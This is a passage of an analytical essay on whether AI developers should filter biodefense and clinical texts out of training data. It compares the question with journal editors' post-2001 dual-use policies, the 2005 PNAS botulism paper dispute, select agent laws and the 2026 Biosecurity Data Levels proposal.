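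Atlas also asked the National Academy of Sciences to convene journal editors, who met in January 2003. A month later, 32 editors and scientists, writing as the Journal Editors and Authors Group, issued the *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003). They accepted that an editor may occasionally conclude that a paper's potential harm outweighs its benefits, and that the paper should then be changed or rejected.

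*Dual-use results and scientific journals* (Campbell, 2005), a talk by the editor of *Nature*, lists the group's members. They included a senior editor at JAMA and Thomas Inglesby, the lead author of JAMA's 1999 anthrax statement, so people who wrote and published clinical guidance helped shape the policy. Officials from the FBI, the CIA and the Department of Homeland Security attended the meeting. These officials wanted scientists to regulate themselves but were not then asking for tighter restrictions.

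By June 2005 the new reviews had changed little. ASM had reviewed more than 500 manuscripts on select agents and withheld none. PNAS, the National Academy of Sciences' journal, had identified more than 100 papers involving Category A agents. Until that spring, it had not rejected, delayed or changed any of them on security grounds. *Nature* and its sister journals had sent several papers to security advisers, but this had not affected their decisions.

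These journals used agent names much as a blocklist does, to pick out papers for a closer look, but a person then read each of those papers. EleutherAI's strong filter removes whatever its blocklist flags. If the journals' reviewers withheld none of 500 papers, the underlying rate at which such papers warranted withholding, in the reviewers' judgment, was very likely below 1 percent.

The editors' record suggests that an agent's name is a poor predictor of whether experts will find a paper dangerous. It doesn't prove that a developer should keep all 500 papers. A developer can reasonably be more cautious than an editor, because rejecting a paper deprives readers of it and leaving it out of training data doesn't.

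Campbell explains that the 2004 National Academies report on dual-use research, from a committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, instead identified seven kinds of experiment that deserved concern. They involved making a pathogen more dangerous or harder to counter, or turning an agent into a weapon. Diagnosing a patient or choosing an antibiotic isn't on the list, whatever the disease. A filter built on these categories would look for what a researcher did to an agent, which is harder to detect than the agent's name but much more relevant to the risk of misuse.

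### The 2005 dispute over a PNAS paper

The first serious test of the editors' policy was a paper on the security of the US food supply by Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University. PNAS had put the paper through its full review procedure, and the referees had approved it. In late May 2005 the US health department asked the journal not to publish it, a request that ScienceNow's *HHS Asks PNAS to Pull Bioterrorism Paper* called unprecedented.

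According to Campbell, Wein had checked with the department beforehand. Officials said they had advised against publication, but Wein denied receiving an answer. The department contacted the Academy only after hearing from a reporter.

Stewart Simonson, the assistant secretary responsible for emergency preparedness, called the paper a "roadmap for terrorists". Department spokesman Marc Wolfson was concerned about how the authors had "packaged" the information, according to RCFP's *Federal officials fail at attempt to veil botulism report* (2005). Wolfson added that the department, not the Academy, would have to deal with the consequences.

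Bruce Alberts, the Academy's president, replied that anyone could find the same data with an internet search. He also argued that sharing the results with only a few officials would leave out many people who could use them, and that open criticism makes an analysis more reliable. Wein acknowledged the risk of helping terrorists but thought publication would make the food supply safer, partly because an informed public could press officials to act.

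PNAS published the paper on June 28, about a month late. *Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005) reported that the journal made no substantive changes and that Simonson still disagreed with the decision. Elisa Harris, a security analyst at the University of Maryland, concluded that the 2003 statement wasn't enough and that editors needed real guidelines for judging a manuscript. Alberts suggested the case as a topic to a new federal biosecurity advisory board, which was about to hold its first meeting.

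This is the closest precedent for withholding defensive writing, and the journal still published the paper. The case is an imperfect guide to clinical text, because the paper analyzed a weakness so that officials could fix it, while a treatment guideline tells doctors how to treat someone who is already ill. The officials who called the paper a roadmap would have had a much harder time saying that about a table of antibiotic doses.

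### How the select agent laws affected research

The laws passed after the anthrax letters restricted access to microbes rather than text, but they are relevant here because researchers measured their side effects on defensive science. Dias, Casman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published the main study in PNAS in 2010, and Morse (2015) describes its method in *Pathogen Security*.

The team compared papers published before and after 2002 on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus. It used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the laws don't cover, as a control. It excluded papers that the rules wouldn't affect, such as reviews, and used two funding databases to calculate the number of papers per million dollars of funding.

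| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Graber wrote in *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* that the control figures stayed the same, but Morse reports the drop shown in the table. If the control figures fell, some costs probably rose for everyone. Dividing by the control's cost increase leaves a rise of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

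The laws may not explain all of that either. Morse, who worked at the CDC, notes that the study didn't consider what kind of research the money paid for, the rising price of laboratory animals, or the cost of animal studies in high-security laboratories. Universities were also asking scientists to charge more of their salaries to grants. Funding had surged too, so some of the money may have gone into projects that took years to produce papers.

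Researchers blamed the rules for delays. In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Grant quotes Army virologist Lisa Hensley as saying that getting into a high-security laboratory took about a month in 1998 and six to nine months by 2010. Some scientists told Casman that paperwork had doubled the time their work took. Yet in a later survey cited by Morse, 93.4 percent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

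CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) reports that several predicted harms did not appear. There was no mass exodus of US scientists and no sign that a few institutions had become gatekeepers. New researchers kept arriving, although many soon left. International collaboration declined for anthrax but not for Ebola.

The total number of papers rose, which hid the damage the laws did. The team found it by dividing the number of papers by funding and comparing the result with a control. Broad benchmark scores could hide a filter's damage in the same way.

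### The case for removing defensive writing

A review of a threat agent gathers facts scattered across many papers. A language model can combine them with what it has learned elsewhere, explain the result to someone with little training, and answer any number of follow-up questions. This is roughly Wolfson's point about packaging, applied to language models. EleutherAI makes a similar argument for filtering.

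Some people have gone further and rejected the idea that scientific knowledge should be public by default. Shea quotes Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist then at the University of Pennsylvania, as saying that "information will kill us in the techno-terrorist age". Neither Caplan nor Wolfson was talking about clinical guidance or training data, so applying their views to either is an extrapolation.

Alberts answered in 2005 that the information was already available. That argument is weaker for a language model than it was for a journal, because finding facts and combining them are different tasks. Rathi and Radford's results also suggest that, at least for small models, scattered mentions are a poor substitute for documents that gather the facts.

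Most clinical documents bring together facts that are of little use to an attacker. A model that combined everything in the 2025 tularemia guideline would mostly learn how to treat tularemia. The case for removing a review from training data is stronger if it also discusses laboratory methods or weaknesses in public defenses, but such reviews are a small part of what doctors need.

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) raises the broader objection that developers can't identify in advance which data points would let a model make risky predictions, so their main option is to exclude large amounts of data, which would probably hinder research. The report was discussing biological datasets, and EleutherAI's results suggest that filtering text does little damage to general knowledge. The objection is stronger for text close to the filter's target, such as biodefense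 medicine.

### The case for keeping it

Alberts and Wein argued that defensive work protects people only if those who need it can find it. Paul Keim, a geneticist at Northern Arizona University, gave the example of the anthrax letters. He said investigators could not have developed their high-resolution method of telling strains apart if the bacterium's genome had been secret.

Keeping clinical guidance is even easier to justify, because CDC publishes it free of charge to save lives and most of it is about care. WMDP was also meant to separate offensive from defensive knowledge, and Marshall and colleagues would remove only their most dangerous tier from training data, so neither position requires a developer to discard treatment guidelines.

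Simonson's side has a reply to each of these points. Public information can become more useful to an attacker when someone organizes it. Authors with good intentions can't control what readers do, and as Wolfson put it, things that benefit us "can also be turned around to harm us". A document that is 95 percent about care may still include a few paragraphs that could help an attacker.

The last point is the most serious, but it justifies removing only those paragraphs, not the whole document. A developer could do that with a finer filter. Atlas had a good reason to oppose such cuts in journals, because other scientists couldn't check the work without the methods. That reason doesn't apply to a training copy, because the full paper is still in the journal.

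The case for keeping ordinary clinical guidance in training data is much stronger. Removing a dosing table has almost no expected security benefit, and even a small medical loss outweighs it. Analyses of how an attack might unfold are harder to judge, and a developer could reasonably leave some out after an expert has read them.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

A more recent proposal would control data before any developer collects it. A group led by Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, introduced Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) in *Science* on February 5, 2026. As *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) explains, the controls focus on new virology data, especially data linking a pathogen's genetic sequence to traits such as how easily it spreads. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, describe the five tiers:

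| Tier | Kind of data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Verified identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people | Approval for each use |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential human pandemic viruses more dangerous | Screening in advance |

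The evidence for the proposal comes from models trained on biological sequences. Leaving viral data out of the training of two such models, ESM3 and Evo 2, made them worse at tasks involving viruses. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the tiers are preliminary. If models can infer a virus's traits from sequences alone, the higher tiers may restrict the wrong data.

Clinical text would fall into BDL-0 because it isn't on any of the other lists. The proposal covers only newly created data, so it would exempt everything already published. The restricted tiers all concern viruses, which leaves out anthrax, plague, tularemia and botulism. Some new laboratory data on smallpox, such as results on resistance to antiviral drugs, could fall into a higher tier, but a guideline on which drug doctors should give would not.

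Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, a senior member of the group, says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that the main worry is models trained on biological data, not off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Inglesby, who led the 1999 anthrax statement, has worked with some of the group on data levels. People can evidently support strict controls on a narrow set of data and still want doctors to have clinical guidance.

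*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia, raises the most practical objection, that restrictions could delay work on a new outbreak. Much early research on the new coronavirus might have fallen into BDL-3 or BDL-4. Bloomfield's group would let expert panels lift restrictions during an outbreak, but in January 2020 nobody knew how large this one would become. Scientists shared the first genome on January 10, and companies were already designing vaccines before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. A panel that waited for certainty could have delayed that work. The post supports the proposal overall but asks for an exception that doesn't require lengthy deliberation.

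An outbreak exception to a training filter would take even longer to have an effect. A developer can change the filter in a day, but a model that has already been trained won't learn the excluded material until someone trains it again. A filter as sensitive to pandemic vocabulary as EleutherAI's could easily discard early clinical reports on the next new disease.

### Where the comparison with journals fails

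Removing a document from training data does much less harm than suppressing it, because removal affects only what one model learns. If PNAS had rejected Wein and Liu's paper, officials, food companies and other scientists might never have read it. A CDC guideline that a developer filters out remains on CDC's website, where any doctor can read it.

A filter also protects less than the restriction Simonson wanted, which was meant to keep information away from everyone who might misuse it, because a filter leaves the source in place. It removes only the help a model would have given by recalling and explaining the material, and for advice on antibiotics that help is probably small.

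Mistakes in filtering training data are harder to notice, however. *Nature*'s policy is to inform authors when security advice has influenced a decision, and Wein and Alberts could argue their case in public. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a deadline for decisions and a right for researchers to appeal. A developer that filters CDC's plague guideline out of a training set doesn't tell CDC, and CDC has nobody to appeal to.

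After 2001, an advocacy group called OMB Watch kept a public list of information that agencies had taken off their websites. Outsiders could compile this list because they had seen the pages before agencies removed them. Outsiders can't see what was in a private training set, so physicians who might object to a missing guideline have no way to learn that it was removed.
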